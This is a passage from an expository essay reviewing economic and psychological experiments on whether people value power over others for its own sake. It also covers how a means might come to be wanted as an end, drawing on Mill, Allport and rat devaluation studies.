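Gidseg ran her experiment with 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, most of them business students. As in the Power Game, a buyer and a passive partner each start with $12.30. The buyer can spend up to $2, and the more she spends, the more she can change her partner's pay.

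If each dollar buys a change of up to $2 in either direction, a buyer who spends 50 cents can set her partner's pay anywhere from $11.30 to $13.30. If she spends a dollar, the range is $10.30 to $14.30. Over 11 rounds, the maximum change per dollar varied from 25 cents to $4. In three rounds a buyer could only raise her partner's pay, and in three others she could only lower it.

Gidseg sorted participants by how often they bought power and what they did with it. Those who bought it in at most one round were labelled selfish. Among the others, benevolent buyers raised their partner's pay at least once and never lowered it, malevolent buyers lowered it at least once and never raised it, and capricious buyers both raised and lowered it. Because the labels are based on behaviour, people with the same label may have had different motives.

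| Type | Share of participants | Average spending per round | Average change in partner's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 28% | $0.56 | +$0.89 |
| Capricious | 37% | $0.93 | +$0.40 |
| Malevolent | 10% | $0.85 | −$1.11 |
| Selfish | 24% | $0.03 | +$0.08 |

The capricious group resembles the students in the Power Game who set erratic amounts for the stranger. Every round began with the same equal payments, so a buyer who cared about her partner's pay had no obvious reason to raise it in one round and cut it in another. Gidseg concludes that capricious buyers don't care what their partners earn and value the power itself. Capricious buyers also spent the most, though the few malevolent buyers spent nearly as much.

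About a third of the selfish group bought power once. All of them used it to help, raising their partner's pay by $2.65 on average, more than benevolent buyers did in a typical purchase. Gidseg suggests they may be kind people who usually think power isn't worth the money, or who dislike having it.

Like Pikulina and Tergiman, Gidseg later offered participants the outcomes they had bought as fixed alternatives to the equal split. Benevolent buyers gave up roughly three-quarters of their purchases for the equal split, capricious buyers about nine in ten, and malevolent buyers nearly all. So even among the buyers who had consistently harmed their partners, most would not pay for the harm alone. But all participants again made the fixed choices last, so the doubt about the order of the tasks in the Power Game applies here too.

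In a second version of the game, the buyer could change only her partner's points, which were worth nothing and merely appeared on his screen at the end. Participants spent an average of 59 cents a round on this ability, compared with 60 cents when real money was at stake. Power may appeal to people even when nothing depends on it, or something other than power may have attracted participants in both versions.

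The Power Game did not show whether buyers care more about the width of the range or about being able to raise the stranger's pay. Gidseg varied the two directions separately. When each dollar bought another dollar of possible increase, participants spent about 12 cents more per round. When it bought another dollar of possible decrease, they spent only about 3 cents more, which could easily be chance. For most people, then, the power to help seems to have been more attractive than the power to harm.

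Benevolent buyers bought more power to raise their partners' payoffs than to lower them, even when only worthless points were at stake. Malevolent buyers favoured the power to lower payoffs when real money was involved, but showed no clear preference otherwise. Gidseg infers that malevolent buyers wanted their partners to have less money, while benevolent buyers valued having the option to help for its own sake. The conclusion about malevolent buyers is tentative because there were only 20 of them.

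### Options that nobody used

Gidseg's design also shows whether people buy more power than they need. A buyer who spends a dollar, for example, can set her partner's pay anywhere from $10.30 to $14.30. If she picks $13.30, she has spent 50 cents more than she needed to reach that amount. Kindness can't explain the extra 50 cents, which she may have spent because she enjoyed having the other amounts available.

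On average, buyers left unused 24% of the range they had paid for. Part of this came from rounds in which they could move their partner's pay in only one direction. A buyer who misread the screen in those rounds might have paid for a chance to raise her partner's pay, found that she could only lower it, and left it alone. Buyers could not make this mistake in rounds that allowed both directions, and they still left 13% unused. Capricious buyers left part of the range unused in more than four out of ten purchases, compared with about one in six for benevolent buyers.

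Gidseg argues that calculation mistakes can't explain this, because the screen displayed the highest and lowest available amounts when the buyer set her partner's pay. But she had already paid by then. If she planned to add a dollar, got the multiplication wrong and bought too much, she would still set the amount she had planned, and her mistake would look like a preference for spare options. However, participants had to pass a quiz on the rules, and they didn't waste less in later rounds, whereas people who are learning from their mistakes usually do. The unused options are therefore useful supporting evidence for a taste for discretion, though 13% is small enough that carelessness could account for a good part of it.

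### Does it matter who knows?

People in powerful positions usually know it, and so does everyone around them. To test whether this is part of the attraction, Gidseg divided her participants into three groups of about 60. In the first, as in the Power Game, both members of a pair made decisions without knowing whose would count. In the second and third, buyers knew that their decisions would determine both players' pay. Partners in the second group learned only that somebody had influenced their earnings. Partners in the third received the buyer's instructions and saw exactly what the buyer had done.

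Buyers in all three groups spent similar amounts and treated their partners in similar ways. This is reassuring for the Power Game, since it gives no sign that students would have paid more if they had been certain of being buyers.

Gidseg's experiment is weaker evidence about recognition in general. Buyers whose decisions might not count spent an estimated 11 cents more per round than those whose partners learned everything, but with groups of this size the true difference could be anywhere from 7 cents less to 28 cents more, and 28 cents is nearly half of average spending. The only person who could recognise the buyer was a stranger in a later session whom she would never meet, which is different from a politician enjoying being recognised in restaurants. Gidseg also suggests that the prestige of real positions may come from having earned them, whereas her buyers got theirs by chance.

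### People who would rather not decide

In the six-country study, almost one person in five turned down bonuses for choosing between the two splits. Only 4% of the classified students in the Power Game showed a dislike of power, and Gidseg found very few such people.

The difference may be due mainly to how the experiments looked for people who dislike power. In the six-country study, people who avoided choosing gave up about 8 pence, or roughly 10 cents, on average. The only bonus for choosing in the Power Game was 25 cents, so anyone willing to give up only 10 cents to avoid choosing would have taken it. Gidseg offered no bonuses. She counted participants as disliking power if they bought none in a round but later gave up a dollar to raise their partner's pay in a fixed choice. Selfish people who hate responsibility would never give up that dollar, so the test would miss them. Gidseg acknowledges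 that her test must miss some people who dislike power.

The most obvious reason for avoiding the decision is to avoid responsibility. A participant who picks (3,000, 1,600) herself, instead of leaving the choice to the delegate, has decided that one stranger will get much less than another. Choosing between two equally good options can also be unpleasant, even when the choice affects nobody, because there is no good reason to prefer either one. And some of the 285 people probably made mistakes.

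A decision can also be unpleasant because other people know about it. In an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), which Gidseg discusses, participants decided how to split $10 with a stranger. They could then withdraw and take $9, leaving the stranger with nothing. Far fewer withdrew if the stranger would not have learned about the decision anyway. This seems to conflict with Gidseg's finding that buyers behave the same whatever their partners know. But unlike the buyers, those participants could keep money at the stranger's expense, which is embarrassing. People may care less about an audience when their own pay doesn't depend on how they treat the other person.

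### Who has a taste for power?

Gomez-Martinez and Herz also tested whether the price each participant paid for power varied with gender, age or personality. Men and women paid about the same. Older people paid more, by about 1.3 points per year of age, or about 40 points over 30 years. None of the five broad personality traits that psychologists usually measure, such as extraversion and agreeableness, predicted how much people paid.

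The average price was positive in all six countries. It was highest in Mexico, at more than three times the American average, and the British also paid more than the Americans. Gomez-Martinez and Herz chose countries that differ in how far people accept hierarchy and how individualistic they are, but six is far too few to show whether either matters.

People who cared more about equality paid less for power. Participants with a γ of 1 paid about 33 points less on average than those with a γ of 0, and the gap was about 43 points among those who answered consistently. So the people most eager to divide money between others tend to mind unequal divisions least. The exact figures are uncertain because the tie-breaking problem affects participants with a γ of exactly 0 or 1, but most participants fell between those values.

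After the experiment, participants rated several ways of governing their country. Those who had paid for power gave higher ratings than the others to army rule and to a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and lower ratings to democracy. They were no keener than the others on government by experts. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, which measures support for some groups being above others, and held more conservative views on social and economic questions.

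Gomez-Martinez and Herz tested whether caring less about equality explains both these people's politics and their payments by comparing people with similar values of γ, the weight a person puts on equality. The links weakened in several cases but mostly remained. γ predicted views on strong leaders, army rule and social hierarchy better than willingness to pay did. Willingness to pay was the better predictor of views on democracy and, in the full sample, of how conservative a person was.

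Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Gomez-Martinez and Herz examined 15 attitudes and traits, and 11 were linked to willingness to pay for power at the usual 5% level after adjusting for age, income, education, personality and similar factors. About one would be expected if there were no real links. But the links are small, and they don't show what causes what. The direction of one link is also unclear. Gomez-Martinez and Herz write in their draft that people who pay for power tend to attribute income differences to effort, but by their own description of the scale, the result means that these people tend to attribute them to luck.

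People who paid to choose scored higher on a psychological questionnaire designed to measure the desire for power than those who didn't, but the link was no longer statistically clear once Gomez-Martinez and Herz adjusted for other characteristics. (The conference abstract reports a positive correlation without this qualification.) They suggest that the questionnaire measures both a love of power and a desire for the status and prestige it brings, while their experiment excludes the second motive.

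That may be right, but another explanation is possible. After the same adjustments, willingness to pay was linked to scores on another questionnaire, which measured how much people want control over events in their own lives. The experiment gave participants no such control, so the people who paid may have liked being in charge of things in general, including other people.

Gidseg also looked for personal traits that predict a taste for power and found little. Students who scored higher on openness to new experience spent more, and agreeable students may have too. But neither trait mattered in the six-country study. She reports no significant link with authoritarianism, which she measured by asking people which qualities are most important in a child.

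The two drafts' results on authoritarian views are closer than they look. In Gidseg's data, participants spent about 5 cents more per round for each additional point they scored on the eight-point authoritarianism scale. This estimate is roughly three times its standard error, so it would pass the 5% significance test that Gomez-Martinez and Herz used. It narrowly missed the much stricter threshold that Gidseg set because she was testing so many traits at once, and it became less certain when she adjusted for demographic differences. Her spending figures also include money that people paid to help or harm their partners, so they measure a taste for power less directly. Giving both groups of participants the same questionnaire would show whether the link with authoritarian views is real.

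## Why do some experiments find a taste for power and others none?

Five experiments have tried to separate a taste for power from the other reasons for wanting to make a decision. They differ in several ways that could explain why their results conflict. (The second column ignores the price of choosing.)

| Experiment | Are the chooser's own earnings at stake? | Her effect on others | Her discretion | If she does not choose | Taste for power |
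|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | yes | she changes the odds of each result | two projects, any effort from 0 to 100 | a bot or a person decides | none detected |
| Neri and Rommeswinkel | yes | she picks a card without knowing which one the other player prefers | two cards | another person decides | 5–8% of participants |
| Pikulina and Tergiman | no | she sets an exact amount | $0 to $16.30 | equal split | 28% (taste for power only) |
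| Gidseg | no | she sets an exact amount | as wide a range as she pays for | equal split | common among buyers |
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz | no | she picks exact amounts | two options | another person decides | 41% |

Differences in what happens when a participant does not choose can't explain why the experiments' results conflict. People paid for power both when another person would otherwise have decided and when nobody would have.

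The percentages make the disagreement look larger than it is. Neri and Rommeswinkel classified participants by the motive that best explained their bids, so someone who strongly disliked interference but also slightly liked power would probably be counted only as disliking interference. In the three experiments that found a taste for power, nobody could interfere with the chooser's earnings, so even a weak liking for power could show up.

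### Own earnings, chance and discretion

In both experiments that found little or no taste for power, the chooser's own earnings depended on her decision. But each compared situations with and without power in which she had the same amount at stake. If motives simply add together, self-interest should cancel out in that comparison. Her earnings could hide a taste for power only by distracting her from it, or by making her choices so variable that a small taste for it couldn't be detected.

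In their six-country study, Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people gave up 2.5% of their points on average in order to choose. In a typical version of the delegation game that Ferreira and colleagues used, a principal could expect about 136 points, so a taste of that size would be about 3.4 points. The French estimate of 5.9 points is therefore as compatible with such a taste as with none, though the Japanese estimate was negative.

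None of the five experiments shows whether people's own earnings distract them from power. An experimenter could find out by running two versions of the Power Game, one of which also ties the buyer's pay to the amount she sets for the stranger. If people stopped paying for the extra discretion in that version, self-interest would be crowding out the taste for power.

Chance better explains the card game's result. Gidseg's buyers spent about as much when their decisions had only a 50% chance of taking effect, so uncertainty about whether a choice will count seems to matter little. But hardly anyone in the computer version of the Power Game paid just to have a stranger's pay drawn at random, so it may matter more whether people know what their choice will do.

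The computer version supports this explanation only in part, because its buyers chose nothing, whereas bidders in the card game chose the other player's card. A closer test would let buyers in the Power Game pick one of two sealed envelopes for the stranger. Chance doesn't explain the delegation game very well either, because a principal knew which project paid the other side more and could make its success more likely by putting in more effort.

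The third possible explanation, that choosing between two cards involves too little discretion to give anyone a sense of power, is the weakest. Participants in the six-country study also had only two options, and 41% of them paid to choose. The Power Game suggests that a narrow choice reduces what people will pay, but that doesn't explain why they would pay nothing.

### Power over people, or just choosing?

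The positive results have a different weakness. People may have paid because they enjoy making choices, whether or not the choices affect anyone.

Gidseg's version with worthless points seems to support this. Participants spent almost as much to change a number on their partner's screen as to change their partner's pay. She attributes the spending to a liking for discretion. But her model includes only preferences about earnings, discretion and recognition, so participants who enjoyed making choices in general, or who wanted something to do, would also appear to like discretion.

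Boredom is a more serious possibility in Gidseg's experiment than in the Power Game, where people who declined still had to type a few characters. Spending nothing ended the round at once, and nobody could collect their payment and leave until everyone had finished. Power was also cheap, because each of the 50 rounds was equally likely to determine a participant's pay. A dollar spent on power therefore cost two cents on average, or one cent if the participant's decisions had only an even chance of counting.

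The order of the games also affected spending, which the near-equal averages don't show. Half the participants played for money first and half for points first, and both groups tended to spend less in their second game. Gidseg's estimates imply that people who played for money first spent roughly 72 cents a round on power over pay in that game, while those who played for points first spent roughly 62 cents a round on power over points. Real money may therefore have made power somewhat more attractive. Among participants who played for money first, malevolent and capricious buyers then bought significantly less power over points than they had bought over pay, but benevolent buyers showed no clear drop.

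Participants also behaved similarly in the two games. Of the 72 capricious buyers, 50 were capricious with points too, and buyers left about a quarter of their range unused in both games. Gidseg had expected them to leave more unused with points, because the amount they chose there did not affect anyone's pay. People who treat worthless points much like money may enjoy the task more than its effects.

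Even so, the points game does not show that people pay for choices that affect nobody. A real partner saw the points on his screen beside his earnings, and a buyer may have enjoyed influencing what he saw. That would still be power over another person, though a trivial form of it.

In the charity version of the Power Game, by contrast, few people paid just to choose when a charity received the money. The two results are compatible if people want to act on a particular person, even without changing his earnings. But the charity's money did eventually affect people, so this version does not test a choice that affects nobody either.

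According to *Allures of Power Data*, the page that accompanies Gidseg's experiment, 86% of participants behaved as if they valued power for its own sake by at least one criterion. One of her criteria is paying for points, so the 86% would include anyone who bought points because they liked choosing or were bored.

None of the three experiments that found a taste for power has a control in which the choice affects neither the person choosing nor anyone else. Meemann's participants paid for choices that affected no one else, but those choices determined their own earnings.

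### A useless choice

*The value of decision-making power in social decisions* (Hausfeld, Fischbacher and Knoch, 2020) comes closest to supplying the missing control. In its experiment, a decision-maker and three other people share 200 points. In the fair allocation, each gets 50. In the unfair one, the decision-maker and a potential delegate get 90 each, and the other two get 10 each. The decision-maker can choose the allocation herself or let the delegate choose. She faces this decision nine times, and delegating changes her own points by between −20 and +20.

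In a second task, she either picks three numbers on a six-sided die or lets the delegate pick them. If the die lands on one of those numbers, everyone gets the unfair allocation; otherwise, everyone gets the fair one. The choice makes no difference, because the chance of each allocation is one half whichever numbers are picked.

Of the 70 decision-makers in the analysis, 51% gave up at least one point to keep the real choice and 27% gave up at least one point to keep the useless one. Those who kept one choice more often also tended to keep the other, with a correlation of about 0.5. However, about 46% of participants kept the real choice more often than the useless one, while 16% did the reverse. This suggests that a liking for making choices explains only part of why people give up points to decide for others.

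The useless choice is an imperfect control. Some people may believe they can pick lucky numbers, and the die still determined what four people earned. Participants also always made the useless choices second, when they may have been less interested. A better control would repeat the six-country study with points for two imaginary accounts that nobody owns or sees. If 41% of people still paid to choose between two equally good splits, there would be little reason to think they wanted power over people.

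### Strong preferences and indifference

Hausfeld and colleagues also tested whether social preferences affect how much people value a decision. Decision-makers who kept the real choice then picked an allocation, which showed whether they always picked the same one. People who always chose the fair split and people who always chose the unfair one kept the decision about equally often. Those who switched between the two kept it less. How much people valued deciding therefore depended on how strongly they preferred an allocation, not on which one they preferred.

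The instrumental account predicts this. It also predicts that people should value the decision less if they expect the delegate to choose as they would, but the experiment found no sign of that. One reason may be that participants earned nothing for guessing accurately what the delegate would do. The sample may also have been too small to detect the effect.

The people who switched between allocations tell us the most about power, because they were probably close to indifferent. According to the curve Hausfeld and colleagues fitted to their data, someone who chose each allocation half the time kept the decision about five times out of nine. A person who keeps it exactly five times decides when delegating brings no extra points, but delegates for a single extra point. Someone who always chose the same allocation kept the decision six times or slightly more, which corresponds to giving up between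 one and five points to keep it.

A price of a point or less does not rule out a small taste for power, even though these people controlled the earnings of three others. Each person in the group stood to earn between 50 and 90 points, and 2.5% of that is only one or two points. With about 30 people in the group, the experiment could not distinguish a taste of that size from none.

The experimenters also tracked participants' eyes and mouse movements. People took longest to decide at prices near the one where they switched from keeping the decision to delegating it, about 3.4 seconds on average compared with at most 2.5 seconds at other prices. They also spent more time looking at the price, which suggests that most of them were weighing it rather than clicking at random. The exceptions were the 7% who kept the decision at every price and often never looked at the button for delegating. They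 may have decided in advance never to delegate, in which case their choices don't show how much they valued keeping the decision.

### What if tastes change?

If people pay more for decisions they care about, an experiment on power has to make sure that the chooser is indifferent between the options. Gomez-Martinez and Herz treat inconsistent answers as the main threat to this. But even a consistent person might have an instrumental reason to keep the right to choose if she expects her tastes to change before she uses it.

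The economist David Kreps (1979) developed the theory behind this objection in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Suppose a woman is booking a restaurant and likes fish and steak equally. She may still prefer a restaurant that serves both, because by the evening she might want one much more than the other. Kreps proved that under certain conditions, a person who values extra options in this way behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes and expected to pick whatever suited them best.

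The same reasoning could apply to the six-country study. A participant who ranks the two splits equally now might expect to prefer one a minute later. If she keeps the choice, she can pick the split she then prefers, whereas a delegate wouldn't know which one that is.

To see how large the change would have to be, suppose that by the time she chooses, the unequal split will be worth *t* points more to her than the equal split or *t* points less, with equal probability. If she chooses, she takes the unequal split when it is better and the equal split when it is not. She therefore gains *t* half the time and nothing the other half. If the delegate chooses without knowing her new taste, the gains and losses cancel out on average. So

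value of keeping the choice = *t* ÷ 2

People who gave up points to choose gave up 163.5 on average, so *t* would have to be 327 points. A participant who is indifferent between the equal split and an unequal split of 3,000 and 1,600 has a weight on equality, γ, of about 0.43. For her, the unequal split is worth 600 − 1,400γ points more than the equal one, and this difference is zero. For it to become 327 points in either direction, γ would have to change by 327 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.23, falling to 0.20 or rising to 0.66. Her point of indifference would move from 1,600 to about 1,330 or 1,800.

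That would be a large change within a few minutes, and the calculation assumes that she values a stranger's points as highly as her own. If a stranger's point is worth only a tenth as much to her, the change has to be ten times larger. Her γ would fall to about −1.9 or rise to about 2.8, both outside the experiment's allowed range of −1/3 to 7/3.

To explain a payment of only 10 points, γ would have to change by about 0.014, or by 0.14 if the participant values a stranger's points at a tenth of her own. Expected changes in taste could therefore explain some of the smallest payments, but probably not the typical one. Tastes that unstable should also have produced inconsistent answers in the first step, but the participants who answered consistently gave up almost as much as the full sample. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the second step involved two new strangers, and participants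 might have expected to feel differently about them.

The Power Game faces a related objection. A buyer who set erratic amounts could have wanted the full range because she felt generous in one round and spiteful in the next, then rejected the same outcomes later because the mood had passed. But if such buyers had felt generous enough to pay for power, they should also have given up money to help the stranger more often than standard students did in the separate fixed choices. They did not, though this comparison does not rule out spiteful moods. Gidseg points out that her buyers set their partner's pay almost immediately after buying power and learned nothing new in between, so their tastes had little time to change.

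Experimenters could test the objection by measuring a participant's point of indifference again after she has chosen. They could also vary the delay between paying and choosing, since flexibility should be worth more when tastes have more time to change. The simplest test would require her to name her choice when she agrees to pay for it. If she still paid, it would not be to keep her options open, because she could not change her mind afterwards.

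## How could something wanted as a means come to be wanted for itself?

An experiment can show that a person will pay for power that brings her nothing else, but not how she came to want it. She may have first wanted power because it was useful, then kept wanting it after it stopped being useful. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), begins with money, which he thought was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People first want it for what it buys. Because they associate having money with getting what they want, having it becomes a pleasure too, and some people come to want to own it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought this desire to own money can keep growing even as the desires it could satisfy fade.

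Mill said much the same about power and fame as about money. Power helps people satisfy so many other wishes that they associate it with all of them, and some come to desire it more than anything else. But power also gives some immediate pleasure, which at least seems natural, whereas money gives none. So in Mill's account, association can turn an existing mild liking for power into a consuming one.

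Suppose a woman joins a town council because she wants a library built. She becomes chair of the planning committee and gets her library, then a park, and people start returning her calls. Twenty years later she has no projects left, but losing the position would make her miserable. Mill would say that holding the position has become part of her happiness.

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought Mill was not entitled to say this, because Mill also claimed that people desire only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore called this claim a "naked and glaring contradiction" of Mill's admission that people want money for itself. A committee chair isn't a pleasure, so if the councillor wants the chair itself, she wants something other than pleasure. Moore's objection damages Mill's proof that happiness is the only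 thing people desire, but not his psychological claim that association can change what people want.

### A new desire or an old habit?

The councillor might also stand for re-election every four years simply because she always has. Mill himself distinguished desire from will, and observed that people can go on willing from habit what they no longer desire. Habit leads a person to repeat a particular action, such as filing nomination papers, whereas someone who desires the result will look for other ways to get it. If the council abolished elections and appointed its chairs, a councillor who desired the chair would start trying to win over whoever made the appointments, while one acting only from habit would have nothing to do.

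The American psychologist Gordon Allport turned the idea of acquired ends into a general theory of motivation. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) opposed psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts. He accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but argued that they then become functionally autonomous, meaning that they sustain themselves, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. In one example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. In another, a businessman who has long been financially secure ruins his health, and sometimes his finances, to carry on with his plans.

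Habit explains much of Allport's experimental evidence just as well. He cites rats that learned a task when hungry and often went on performing it when full, and factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew the bonus for it. The sailor is a better case because he no longer has a routine at sea to continue. But he may have loved the sea from his first voyage, in which case he went for the wages and found something he was already disposed to like.

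Allport's example of a reluctant mother avoids this problem. At first she is indifferent to her child or even hates it, and cares for it because she fears the law and her neighbours' opinion. Through caring for the child she comes to love it, and she stands by it even when it grows up to be a disgrace and a drain on her money. If this happens as Allport describes, a means has become an end. However, he offers it as a familiar pattern and reports no measurements of actual mothers.

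The psychologist William McDougall objected that if useful activities turn into motives, the most practised activities should become the strongest motives, yet hardly anyone longs to get dressed. Allport conceded the point and revised his theory. He now held that a skill drives a person only while she is still mastering it, and that interests such as art and science last because nobody ever finishes with them. Power seems to qualify, since there is usually a larger office to win or a rival to hold off. If Allport is right, a post with complete and unchallenged authority over something small should lose its appeal fairly quickly.

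### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists can test whether an animal still performs an action as a means to a reward by using outcome devaluation. They train the animal to work for a food, make the food worthless to it, and see whether it keeps working. They give it no food during the test, because tasting the devalued food after each action could discourage even a habit.

Adams and Dickinson, two Cambridge psychologists, published the classic experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and the other to dislike the free food, using injections of lithium chloride that made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats returned to the lever,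 those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed it less than the others, which indicates that the rats had been pressing to get that food.

The result depends on how much training the animals have had. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found, and many later studies confirmed, that rats press less for spoiled food after moderate training but keep pressing after very long training. Long practice doesn't always have this effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that, after at least 100 sessions of working for alcohol, still pressed less when they had just been allowed to drink some.

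An animal that keeps working for a worthless reward may be acting from habit. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats kept pressing a lever for food that had made them ill. They did visit the food tray less often, which shows they had learned that the food was bad.

An animal may also keep working for a reward because it has not found out that the reward is worthless. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They made half the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats cut back on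 the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again after being ill. People could make the same mistake. A retired general might seek a seat on a company's board because rank has always brought him respect, and discover only later that board members get very little respect.

Or the animal may have come to want something that used to lead to the reward. An experimenter can distinguish this from habit by testing whether the animal will learn a new action to get that thing, since a habit can't explain an action the animal has never performed.

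| Why the animal worked for a signal of food | Old action, once the animal knows the food is worthless | New action that brings only the signal |
|---|---|---|
| As a means to the food | stops | does not learn it |
| From habit | continues | does not learn it |
| For the signal itself | continues | learns it |

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) carried out this kind of test in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. According to Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, they showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, and then made the sugar water worthless by pairing it with illness. When they then gave the rats a lever that switched on the cue but delivered no sugar water, the rats pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become a reward of its own. This assumes the rats knew by then that they disliked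 the sugar water, but he reports that a later experiment by K. A. Burke and colleagues supported the result.

Learned reward can also pass from one signal to another. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, which Rigoli discusses, animals learned that a light came before food and later that a tone came before the light. When the food lost its value, they stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone. Rigoli infers that the light was still partly a means to food, while the tone had become entirely an end. This goes slightly beyond the evidence since, as he acknowledges, researchers haven't yet tested whether animals would work for such a tone after the food loses its value. The review *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* also cites evidence that a signal like the tone, which is paired with another signal rather than with the reward, can stay linked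 to the original reward.

The order of learning matters too. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats pressed a lever for a new cue if they had met it together with a cue that already signalled sugar. They didn't press for it if they had learned to connect the two cues before learning that the other one signalled sugar. The new cue was linked to sugar by the same two steps in both cases, so an indirect link to a reward isn't enough to make a cue rewarding. A new cue seems to become rewarding by occurring with something the animal already values, which is close to what Mill proposed for money and power.

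These experiments show that rats can come to want a means for itself, at least while the test lasts, but they don't show that people come to love power this way. Allport noted that ordinary conditioned responses die out unless the original reward sometimes returns, and the laboratory cue might lose its appeal after a few weeks without sugar. But the councillor's power never becomes completely useless. Every returned phone call renews the association, which may keep her liking for power alive but also makes it hard to tell whether she still wants power as a means.

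Experiments on the taste for power could test whether associating power with money strengthens that taste. For an hour, some participants would earn money by making decisions about other people's pay, while others earned the same amount by some other task. Both groups would then state how much they would pay for the right to decide, as in the six-country study by Gomez-Martinez and Herz. If the first group would pay more, the association with money would have strengthened their taste for power. To rule out habit, the decisions offered at this stage should look quite different from those the first group made earlier.

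People might also come to want power for itself without ever having found it useful. Rigoli argues that people adopt goals they see others pursue, a process he calls imitative incentive learning. A child whose parents constantly talk about who got which job may want to be in charge before she has any use for power.

### A liking for rank

Mill left open whether the immediate pleasure of power is innate. If it is, natural selection could explain it. Rigoli sets out the general principle that when getting something helps a species survive, evolution can build in a desire for it. A hungry animal, for example, wants to eat without having to know what food does for its body.

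Natural selection could have led people to enjoy rank for itself. Suppose that among our ancestors, individuals with high rank got more food, allies and mates, and so left more surviving children. Suppose also that those who enjoyed rank more tended to rise higher, and that their children inherited some of this enjoyment. Over many generations, the enjoyment of rank would spread. Nobody would need to work out that rank leads to more descendants, which would be difficult anyway because the benefits come years later and in many different ways.

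People like rank because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but they may want it for itself. Similarly, people who use contraception still want sex, even though the desire evolved because it led to reproduction. An evolutionary explanation of the love of power therefore doesn't show that people want power only as a means. Some writers make a parallel argument about artificial agents shaped by training.

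There is little evidence for an innate liking of this kind. Rigoli finds good support for two sorts of innate motive beyond basic physical needs. Very young children seek closeness and cooperation with adults in every culture studied, and they are often curious about new things even when this brings no other benefit. Neither motive is a desire to rank above others or to decide what happens to them.

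Even solid proof that high rank brought more children wouldn't show that selection favoured a desire for power itself. Strong or clever individuals might have risen without enjoying power, and then selection would have favoured strength or cleverness. Or selection might have produced only a general ability to learn new rewards, with each person learning to like power because it is useful. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that the average price of power was positive in all six of their countries, but people could have learned to like power in all six, since it is useful in each. Evidence from children too young to have benefited from power would be more informative.

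A liking for rank also differs somewhat from a taste for power over others as defined in the experiments. Someone who enjoys rank may want to be admired and served first, but setting an anonymous stranger's pay gives her neither benefit.

### Influence or freedom?

The psychologist David McClelland treated the desire for power as a lasting trait that varies from person to person. He and his colleagues inferred its strength from stories people wrote instead of asking them directly. Participants look at a few ambiguous pictures and write a short story about each. Coders then count passages in which a character tries to control, persuade or impress others, gives unsolicited help, provokes strong feelings in someone, or worries about reputation. They adjust for story length, since longer stories have room for more such passages.

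Suppose a picture shows a ship's captain talking to a passenger. A story in which the two chat about the weather doesn't score for power, but one in which the captain orders the passenger below and everyone on deck falls silent does. A story in which the captain talks the passenger out of a foolish investment might also score, because McClelland's power motive is a concern with having an impact on others, whether good or bad.

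The score can measure how much a person thinks about influence, but not why she wants it. A story about a mayor who forces through a new hospital counts toward the score whether its writer enjoys giving orders or cares about hospitals. The scoring also counts fame and reputation, which the experiments on the taste for power try to exclude. The Operant Motive Test, a later picture test, scores autonomy separately from power, so researchers can distinguish a wish to influence others from a wish to be free of their influence.

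Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, asked whether people desire power to influence others or to be free from others' influence, which they call autonomy. A senior position can feel like either. Their description of autonomy includes being master of one's own fate, so it covers control over one's own life as well as non-interference. They ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, some measuring how people experienced power and how much they desired it, and others manipulating these experiences.

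People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, but experiencing it as influence did not predict how much they wanted it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not. Lammers and colleagues conclude that people want power to control their own lives rather than to control other people. If so, people want power over others mostly as a means to autonomy.

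The finding about what satisfies the desire for power can be read another way, because some desires grow when people satisfy them. Allport thought lasting interests never reach completion, and someone who loves influence might want more of it after getting some. Her desire for power would then stay as strong as before, even though influence was what she wanted. The finding that the experience of influence doesn't predict the desire for power is harder to reconcile with people wanting influence, though an average could hide a minority who do.

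An earlier set of studies offers similar evidence. Ena Inesi and colleagues proposed in *Power and Choice* (2011) that power over others and choice in one's own life both satisfy a need for personal control, so each can substitute for the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, they found that people who lack power want more choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power. The psychologist Adam Galinsky worked on both these studies and the nine described earlier, so the two sets are not entirely independent.

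*Allure of Power* concludes instead that many people value power over others intrinsically. Both conclusions may be right, because Lammers and colleagues studied the desire for power in general. In real positions, power comes with a good deal of autonomy, whereas the buyers in the *Allure of Power* experiment could gain none.

If people seek influence to gain autonomy, they may be disappointed. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498. According to the University of Kent's *Gaining influence over others does not increase autonomy*, the participants, from the United States, Britain, Germany and India, recalled events in which their influence or autonomy was high or low. When people lacked autonomy they also tended to lack influence, but high influence did not go with high autonomy. A further study of 266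 people supported this pattern.

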